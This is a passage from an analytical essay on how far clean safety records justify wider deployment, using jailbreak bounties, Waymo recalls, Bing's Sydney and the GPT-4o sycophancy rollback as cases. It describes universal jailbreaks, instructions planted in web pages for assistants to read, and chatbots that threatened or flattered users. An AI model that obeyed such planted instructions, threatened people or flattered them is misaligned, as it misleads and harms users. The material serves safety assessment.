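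A list will still omit protections that nobody has recognised, as Ariane 4's trajectory shows, so the safest precaution is to test the whole system under the new conditions. The Ariane engineers had not tested the inertial platform with Ariane 5's expected trajectory. After the explosion, investigators ran the platform's software in a simulation with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends complete tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as feasible. For a chatbot, that would mean testing with the target platform's own interface, filters and memory, using conversations written by people from the target population.

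## What does the record show once people try to cause failures?

A clean record from ordinary users puts almost no limit on how often an attacker will succeed. The bounds calculated so far apply to conversations sampled from whatever users happen to ask. An attacker instead searches for a request that makes the system fail and, having found one, can send it repeatedly.

### Choosing requests instead of sampling them

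Suppose people who want to embarrass the example chatbot's developer send it only crisis messages. The crisis class then makes up 100% of their use instead of 0.1%, so the scale factor is 1,000 and the upper bound is 3 failures in 1,000 conversations. No mix of the two classes gives a higher bound.

But that bound applies to the average crisis message, and an attacker can choose unusual ones. If one wording in 10,000 always made the chatbot fail and the others never did, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 crisis conversations in the old record used it. A program that tried one random wording per second would find it in about three hours on average, and the attacker could then make the chatbot fail every time. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased harmful requests, they found that wording can matter this much. A person would probably need fewer attempts than the program, because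 people learn from near misses and read what others have published.

An attacker who wants a screenshot for the newspapers may need only one failure, and persistence would be enough to get it even if every crisis message carried the same risk. At a rate of 3 failures in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one failure. For any *n*, a record of *n* clean conversations is compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next *n*.

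The detection rate is likely to fall too. A distressed user or a relative may complain about a bad reply, but someone who has tricked a chatbot into giving them what they wanted has good reason not to report it. A developer that relies on user reports could miss nearly all of these failures.

### When is an attack worth the effort?

A developer could treat attacks as one more request class. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack and one attack in ten succeeded, attacks would add 10 failures per million conversations, more than three times the bound from the clean record. But the share of attacks depends on what attackers stand to gain, which changes as a product grows.

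Suppose an attacker must spend $20,000 to develop an attack on an assistant that can make payments, and the attack takes $200 from one user in every 1,000. That is an average of 20 cents per user, so the attacker would break even at 100,000 users. They would lose $18,000 if the assistant had 10,000 users and make $180,000 if it had a million. A clean record among the first 10,000 users might therefore mean only that nobody had thought the assistant worth attacking.

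Connecting an assistant to more accounts has a similar effect, because an attacker can take more from each victim. Both changes came at about the same time in OpenAI's wider release of Dots. Attackers don't need to be subscribers, since they can plant instructions in a web page or email that an assistant will read. Not all attackers want money. Those who attacked Tay seem to have wanted an audience, and a popular product offers a bigger one.

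Attackers can also change while the product and its users stay the same. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, though experts had still not seen more exploitation of the weaknesses that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

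These attackers used AI against organisations rather than trying to trick chatbots, but their attacks show how a safety record can go out of date. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers had combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made attacks faster and cheaper. If each serious attack has a 1% chance of finding an organisation's weak spot, an organisation that faces ten attacks a year has a 90% chance of a clean year. With 200 attacks a year, that chance falls to 13%, even though its defences are as good as before.

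The timing suggests that the newest part of a record is the least reliable. The NCSC dated the rise to September, yet in early November experts had not noticed more exploitation. AI-assisted attacks may have replaced other kinds at first, or reports may have taken weeks to arrive. If reports were late, a company that had seen few attacks reported for October would have been reassured too early.

### What can vetted users show about the public?

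Anthropic offers the same model to a vetted group and to everyone, with different safeguards. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient, but released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. The current versions, from 9 November, are Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use.

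Experience with the vetted group is good evidence of what the model can do, and so of what the safeguards for the public need to block. It can also reveal mistakes the model makes when nobody is trying to cause them, such as damaging a customer's files. These mistakes are likely to recur when members of the public give the model similar work.

The record is much weaker evidence about misuse. Anthropic chose these organisations because it trusted them, so very few of the users had bad intentions, and the record puts almost no useful limit on how often such users would cause harm. The vetted users also worked with some of the safeguards switched off, so even a long period without incidents would not have tested the filters needed to stop misuse by the public.

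What counts as a failure also changes. Anthropic explains that security professionals routinely make some of the same requests as criminals, such as asking for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and that the difference is who is asking and with what authority. If vetted testers asked for 10,000 exploits against their own systems and got 9,000, their record would show 9,000 successes and no failures, but the same 9,000 replies would all be failures if they went to people without permission. For such requests, a model that is more useful to the vetted group would also be more dangerous without safeguards.

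Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the safeguards with allowing the company to offer Fable to all users. Anthropic doesn't claim that the vetted group's experience shows the public will be safe. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* acknowledges that releasing such a capable model to everyone carries risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and says that less capable models answer many of the queries in these areas. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* predicted that people who could profit from cyberattacks would be motivated to get around the safeguards.

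Starting with vetted defenders can also reduce the harm from a later public release, even if their record doesn't help predict how the public will behave. Attackers can no longer use any flaw that the defenders fix before that release. The NCSC's head said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

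### Thousands of hours without success

Developers can get more relevant evidence by paying people to attack their systems. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a bug bounty rewards outsiders who find them. If nobody succeeds, the developer has a clean record measured in hours of attempted attacks instead of the number of conversations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a programme of this kind at Anthropic, which tested filters meant to stop a Claude model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*,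 reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

The participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One report seemed to meet that standard until the researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the filters, which let through some text after a filter had flagged it, so they didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it makes sense in a study of filters, but a developer assessing a whole product should count it, because the harmful text reached the user.

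If every hour of effort has the same chance of success, applying the rule of three to the 4,720 hours gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. None of the 183 attackers succeeded, so the same rule gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of such people who could find one.

A wider group tried soon afterwards, when Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight levels, each requiring an answer to a forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000.

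The four successes in the public challenge mainly show how little the invited group's 183 failed attempts had ruled out. Four successes among 339 participants is 1.2%, if each team is counted as one person, and the invited group's clean record had left open a rate of up to 1.6%. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the invited group was too small or too similar. The safeguards may also have been easier to beat in the public challenge. Sharma and colleagues say that their prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, and the public challenge probably used a later version.

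Total hours are also a poor measure because they don't show how long each person kept trying. The 183 participants averaged about 26 hours each. If a jailbreak takes one skilled person 200 hours of continuous work, a thousand people who each give up after 26 hours will never find it. As with repeat users of a chatbot, the number of people can matter more than the total amount of use, but here a few very persistent people may matter most.

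The total also depends on whose effort is counted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes tests of a newer system, counts only queries from participants whose queries the filters refused more than 5% of the time. This sensibly excludes people who joined for free access to the model. It would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to be refused very rarely, though any jailbreak they reported would presumably still count.

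### From hours to money

At $100 an hour, the bound of 1,570 hours comes to $157,000. If the assumptions hold, finding a universal jailbreak for the prototype would cost at least that much on average. An attacker who expected to earn a million dollars from it might still try. But a participant who expected to need that many hours would not have continued for a $15,000 prize, so the clean record may partly reflect the size of the prize.

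*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of less than $300. All four models could have equally clean records among office workers, even though Grok and Gemini are easier to misuse.

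A price is more useful than a failure rate because it doesn't depend on how many attackers there were during the test. But it applies only to the person who finds the technique, and once they publish it, everyone else can use it almost for free. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, along with how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how much effort it takes to use.

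Public release also increases the total effort spent on attacks. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours a week attacking the prototype, they would match the whole two-month bounty in a little over three days. At the upper bound, they would find about six universal jailbreaks a week. A developer therefore needs to be able to detect successful attacks and respond to them. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. It keeps data from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

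Attempts to cause failures don't replace a record of ordinary use, because bounty hunters look for answers the developer has forbidden, and a person in crisis can get a bad reply without trying to cause one, as in Anthropic's simulated crisis conversations.

### Fable 5 in its first three days

Before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that lasted more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours. Outside testing organisations hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

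*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that runs bounties, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. On 12 June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

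Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor. The technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. At the end of June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic responded similarly to another researcher's public claim, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

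Fable 5 therefore had a clean record in those three days only if failure means a universal jailbreak rather than any bypass. Both sides have a stake in the definition, since Anthropic benefits from a narrow one and 0DIN sells its knowledge of jailbreaks. But 0DIN's figures support Anthropic's claim to have improved, because 91 known jailbreaks had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough because the suspension cut the testing of Fable 5 short.

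I think the narrow definition was the wrong one for deciding whether to launch, because a bypass that Anthropic considered minor took the product offline for almost three weeks.

 

The definition can also change over time. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have. Its example is a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but the same reply would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The NCSC's report shows the opposite trend, with old weaknesses becoming more dangerous as attacks get cheaper.

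Each new version of the model or its filters also needs new attacks, because the earlier attacks targeted a different system. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, when it tested Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in June. If a later version's record looks cleaner, it matters whether the people most likely to break it had the chance to try.

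## Do staged rollouts catch failures before they spread?

A staged rollout can catch a failure early if the first users resemble the later ones, somebody measures the failure, and the developer stops when it appears. Each condition has gone unmet in recent rollouts of driverless taxis and chatbots. The developer needs different early users if the first group was unrepresentative, a new measurement if nobody measured the failure, and a rule about when to stop if a warning was ignored.

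Even a developer that gets all of this right has to decide how fast to expand.

### The confidence horizon

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further use a clean record supports. This amount, the *confidence horizon*, is how much future use there can be while the probability that nothing goes wrong stays above a required level, such as 95%.

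The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never fail. If it has one, nobody knows how often it will fail, so the method assumes the least favourable rate. Write x for the chance that a faulty system would have got through the use so far without failing, and k for the planned further use as a multiple of that past use. The confidence that the further use will also be clean is

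[P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

at whichever value of x makes it lowest. For P = 0.92 and k = 5, the lowest value is just over 95%, at x = 0.69. A fault that showed itself much more often would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. The least favourable fault has a 69% chance of surviving the first stage and only an 11% chance of surviving both.

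After a clean year, an assessor who was 92% sure at the start can be 95% confident about five times as much further use. That much use would take five years with a fleet of constant size, but less time with a growing one. If new cars join at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of the elapsed time. Total use therefore reaches six times the first year's amount (that year plus five times as much again) after √6, or about 2.45, years. One year has already passed, so the 95% confidence covers only about the next 17 months.

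| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further use at 95% confidence, relative to past use | Further time with steady growth, relative to time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon much more. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. This cuts the horizon to about ten months, from the ten years it would have been with five vehicles. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

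The 95% applies to each step separately. An assessor with a prior of 50% could still expand the rollout by a fifth at a time, but growing a thousandfold would take 38 such steps, and the chance of a failure at some step could approach 50%.

The prior is also hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues think that a simple, well-verified safety system for a vehicle in a mine or factory might be free of dangerous faults, but they don't expect assessors to have much confidence of this kind about cars in city traffic. For a short early period, they let the assessor use a weaker belief, that the failure rate is negligible rather than zero. A chatbot's developer would need this weaker belief. If the developer were 92% sure that the rate was below one failure per billion conversations, allowing for a negligible rate instead of zero would add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a failure in the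 next five million.

All these figures assume that people keep using the system in the same way. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a future fleet will operate. If the mix of users changes in a known way, the scale factor can correct for it. The example chatbot's million clean conversations count as 20,000 in the population where 5% of conversations involve a crisis, so its horizon there is 100,000 conversations instead of five million. If the new users make a class of request that the old record doesn't contain, the horizon is zero. A fault that affects only those requests could have survived any amount of past use, so the assessor is left with the original 92%.

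### What a small stage changes

Suppose the chatbot fails ten times per million conversations in a new population. The first failure will come after 100,000 conversations on average, whether those take 100 days or 15 minutes. Expanding slowly limits how many more failures happen before anyone responds, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

Suppose a chatbot fails once in every 100,000 conversations, and its developer takes a week to respond to the first failure. At 1,000 conversations a day, the chatbot will have another 7,000 in that week, and probably no second failure. At 10 million a day, it would have about 700 more failures. A stage therefore protects people only if it is small enough that few failures occur before the developer responds, so a developer that responds faster can use larger stages.

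### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, argued in a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, that companies shouldn't use early mishap-free testing to justify further testing, because doing so exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same objection to phased releases of new software and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which is where Bishop and colleagues' calculation starts.

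The objection is strongest for the first stage, which has no clean record behind it. The first driverless cars produce evidence by putting nearby pedestrians at risk, and those pedestrians haven't agreed to it. Bishop and colleagues' own table supports part of the objection. To be 95% confident of safety over a hundred times as much use as before, an assessor needs a prior confidence that also rounds to 95%, so the clean use adds almost no confidence.

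Koopman would instead have the developer expand when its *safety case* holds up. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Any event that contradicts the argument would count against expansion, even if nobody was hurt. For the example chatbot, the argument might depend on a filter that stops replies encouraging self-harm. If the filter missed a reply planted to test it, the developer would have to repair the argument before adding users, no matter how many clean conversations the chatbot had completed. Koopman and Wagner (2020) similarly argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* that a decision to deploy should combine testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

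A safety case can also rest on a false assumption, as the reuse of Ariane 4's software did, and someone still has to be the first user. Koopman's alternative is therefore better as a condition for entering each stage than as a replacement for stages. It would also count near misses, which an injury record omits.

### Waymo from city to city

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest public record of a staged expansion. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Before opening in a new city, it typically drives there with people behind the wheel and then gives driverless rides to its employees. It also checks each software release against its own acceptance criteria and safety case, and obtains any permits a state requires.

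By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives its rate of crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, and the rate for human drivers in the same area.

| City | Driverless miles, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
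| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human crash rates come from police reports and local mileage. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most and raises them to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The comparison excludes freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

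On this measure, the record transferred well. Using Phoenix's rate to predict the rates in the other four cities would have been wrong by a factor of about 1.5 at most, even though human rates differ by a factor of more than three. Using the 71% reduction would have worked less well, predicting almost three times the actual rate in San Francisco. But these totals combine several years and many versions of the software, so they don't show how accurate a forecast would have been on the day service began in each city.

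Serious crashes provide less evidence. Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers have 0.22 per million miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles. A driver with the local average rate would have had a 15% chance of the same record.

An independent comparison found different results for individual cities than Waymo did. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, including those that only damaged property. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco has the largest reduction in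 Waymo's injury figures but a much smaller one in IIHS's comparison, so any conclusion about whether safety transferred between cities depends on the kind of crash, the period and the comparison used.

IIHS also found that companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS president David Harkey said the data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

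### A flood in San Antonio

Waymo expects the process behind its record to produce similar safety in new areas. The crash rates support that expectation for injuries, but the cars have also failed in ways that the rates don't measure. Companies must explain such defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they recall vehicles. A recall of a driverless fleet can involve only a software update or new limits on where the cars drive.

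On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept driving. The flood washed it into a creek. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the company had started service in the city only in February and limited it to 60 square miles.

The recall covered systems going back to March 2022, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists no earlier event. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove about 101 million more in the next six months, or 0.59 times as many. If conditions had stayed the same and no car had driven into a flood before, an assessor who was only 75% sure at the start that the fault didn't exist could have been 95% confident that no car would drive into a flood in those six months. But conditions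 had changed, because the cars had evidently had too few chances to meet deep water on fast roads in the old cities.

The early cities were unrepresentative in this respect, but the small rollout in San Antonio limited the damage to the loss of one empty car. That same day, Waymo restricted its whole fleet's driving in places and weather with a high flood risk. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

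### Closed freeway lanes

The first response to a failure can be too narrow. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

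Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that by November Waymo had issued another recall, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The cars are off freeways until there is a final fix.

Waymo noticed these failures and acted on them, but it mistakenly treated a repair prompted by one kind of closure as sufficient for others. The seven entries in one day also show why miles driven by a fleet aren't independent evidence. Every car runs the same software, so one confusing construction site can cause many of them to fail before anyone intervenes.

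In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects more such cases as fleets grow, because more cars in more cities will meet more rare situations. There are so many different rare situations that together they matter. He compares training data with a million lottery tickets, which probably don't include a grand prize even though somebody eventually wins one. He adds that retraining may not fix a fault even after engineers have found it.

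### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for buses in Austin and then drove past. Waymo attributed this to new software rather than a new city. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then moved off because they calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and knows of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November.

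A limited first stage might easily have missed the problem. If a tenth of the fleet had run the software for four weeks, and citations had come at the same rate per car, Waymo could have expected about 0.7 citations, with a 51% chance of none.

Crash statistics would not have shown that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, because the cars didn't hit anyone in these incidents, and Austin has the lowest injury rate of Waymo's five cities. The school district found the violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). NHTSA's investigation began with media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's own monitoring also found a case on 22 September, which the company considers the first. But the district's count of 20 starts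 in the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). There may therefore have been earlier cases that Waymo missed or that had another cause.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It told the district on 5 November that a fix was in place, but the district then reported five violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

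In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24. One of these violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, reports that a car stopped on 12 January and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on, a failure that a car-park test of the software wouldn't have caught.

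Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus again on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That period includes several months of school. Austin had seen about one violation a week in the autumn, and its cameras were still there, so the improvement is probably real in Austin. The lack of citations is weaker evidence about cities where buses have no cameras. It also doesn't justify Waymo's decision to keep driving during school hours in November, when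 new violations already contradicted the claim that the fix worked.

### Bing's trials in India

Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed problems during a trial well before its international launch. Microsoft opened a preview to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which the bot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened them. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model, and on 17 February limited each one to five turns.

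Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user complained on the company's public support forum that "Sidney" was misbehaving, and pasted in abusive replies in which the bot said nobody would listen to a complaint about it. The writer Gary Marcus drew attention to the post after the February launch. So the hostility that shocked people in February had already appeared in the trial, though a single complaint doesn't show how common it was or whether the trial also produced anything like the declaration of love.

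The Indian users may not have been talking to the same system. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was based on earlier models. In 2024, after first denying it, the company told the *New York Times* that some of its tests in India had included an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But the Indian trial took place outside the lab, and it had produced a warning. Outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible for the launch read the complaint and decided to go ahead, or never saw it. If they read it, they needed a rule for stopping. If they never saw it, they needed a way for complaints to reach them.

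### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a clearer example of a stage that measured the wrong thing. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and too ready to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the old version on Monday. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

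OpenAI explained in May what its checks had missed. It had given the new version to a small share of users, and their reactions compared well with those of users who still had the old one. But people often like being flattered, so their reactions could improve as the model's flattery got worse. Testing the update on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

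Nothing suggests that the early group was unusual. The failure was mainly one of measurement, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch covered sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway because users reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy to its launch tests, and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the comparison with users looked good.

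OpenAI also planned to let some people volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteers could give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up, but they may represent other users less well than a random sample would.

### Opening Dots to cheaper subscriptions

OpenAI's Dots assistants reached Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to say how that stage has gone. But the confidence horizon shows how much reassurance the autumn's experience with Pro subscribers could provide. If the first stage lasted twelve weeks without a certain kind of failure, the prior was 92%, and the wider release multiplies use by ten, the horizon would be five times twelve weeks, divided by ten, or six weeks.

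This would apply only if Plus subscribers used Dots the same way as people who pay for the most expensive plan, who may have more technical skill or ask for different things. The new users in Europe also speak other languages and are subject to other laws. Earlier use can't predict failures involving the password manager, because OpenAI added it at about the time of the expansion.

OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty by giving the password manager to Pro subscribers first, or by leaving it out when it opened Dots to Plus subscribers. It could still compare a random group of Plus subscribers who have the feature with a group who don't. A Dots user may never notice that an assistant has shared something it shouldn't have, so satisfaction measures could mislead OpenAI, as they did with GPT-4o.

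### Who should come first?

The formula for the scale factor also shows how to choose an early group. The upper bound in the target population is 3 × the largest pᵢ/nᵢ, where pᵢ is a request class's share of future use and nᵢ is the number of clean conversations in that class. For a stage of fixed size, this bound is lowest when each class has the same share in the stage as it will have later. A random 1% of eventual users is therefore a better first stage than every subscriber to one plan, even if both groups have the same number of conversations.

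For the example chatbot, a first stage of 30,000 conversations would include 1,500 with people in crisis under the new mix of users, compared with about 30 under the old one. The random sample exposes some vulnerable people at the start, so the developer should first test crisis conversations offline and have people ready to read the real ones quickly. Leaving vulnerable users until last would spare them the early stages, but they would then use a chatbot that nobody had tried with people like them, when it had the most users.

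Even a random sample of users won't reveal failures that occur only at scale. People may start attacking a public bot only once it is popular. Koopman gives the example of a power cut, when many driverless cars could need remote assistants at once. The staff might easily handle a fleet of fifty but be overwhelmed by a fleet of thousands. The developer has to simulate such a surge because a small stage won't produce one.

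When a random sample isn't possible, as with a new country, the developer should avoid changing the system at the same time as the users. In the two-city model, a developer with little confidence that the new city is no worse than the old one must rely mostly on evidence from the new city. Updating the software at the same time lowers that confidence further and makes any failure harder to explain.

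### How large and how long should each stage be?

A developer can work out how large a stage to allow from the speed of its own response. Write N for the number of relevant clean conversations so far, d for the detection rate and R for the days between a failure and an effective response. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(d × N). If the developer will tolerate H failures during those R days, daily use should be at most

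H × d × N / (3 × R)

Naming H may be uncomfortable when a failure means encouraging self-harm, but every schedule implies some value for it.

Better monitoring makes a launch safer and also allows it to go faster. Suppose H is 1. If crisis conversations go wrong equally often in both populations, the chatbot's old record counts as 20,000 relevant conversations. A developer that detects half of all failures and takes a week to respond could then start with about 480 conversations a day, while one that detects them all and responds within a day could start with about 6,700. The limit rises as clean conversations accumulate, so the first developer could double use every 29 days and the second every two days.

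Under these limits, the slower developer would bring the bound down to 100 failures per million after about six and a half weeks, and the faster one after little more than a day. A day is too short to reveal some harms. If a damaging relationship with a chatbot takes three months to develop and another two weeks to come to light, a developer would need a stage of at least three and a half months to detect it. The developer could expand sooner for other uses while limiting how long new users can carry on a single relationship with the bot, so that the first group always has the longest relationships.

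A stage can also miss conditions that depend on the time of year. One that runs only in July will include few school buses and little homework, and one that ends before the rainy season will include few floods. A developer that can't wait for these conditions can exclude them from the release, as Waymo did with roads at risk of flooding, and treat them as a separate stage later.

Before a stage starts, the developer should decide which events will halt it and who can order the halt. Otherwise good overall figures may outweigh a specific warning, as they did with GPT-4o. After a repair, the developer should also restart the count for the failure it is meant to fix. The 12 citations in Austin came at a rate of about 1.7 a week, so even if the update had done nothing, there would have been a 3% chance of two clean weeks after it. With a tenth of the cars, the chance would have been 71%, and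 the developer would have needed about 18 clean weeks to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

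## When do regulators and safety standards accept an old record?

Regulators and standards bodies rarely accept an old safety record on its own. They usually want evidence that the new use resembles the old one, that somebody was recording failures, and that the product hasn't changed. Several also require data from the new setting. Rules for AI models deal mainly with changes to the model, and much less with changes in who uses it.

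### Industrial software

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. Bishop and Povyakalo list five assumptions that engineers must make under it before they calculate an upper bound from clean tests of a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown:

- The mix of test cases is the same as the mix in operation.
- The tests are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
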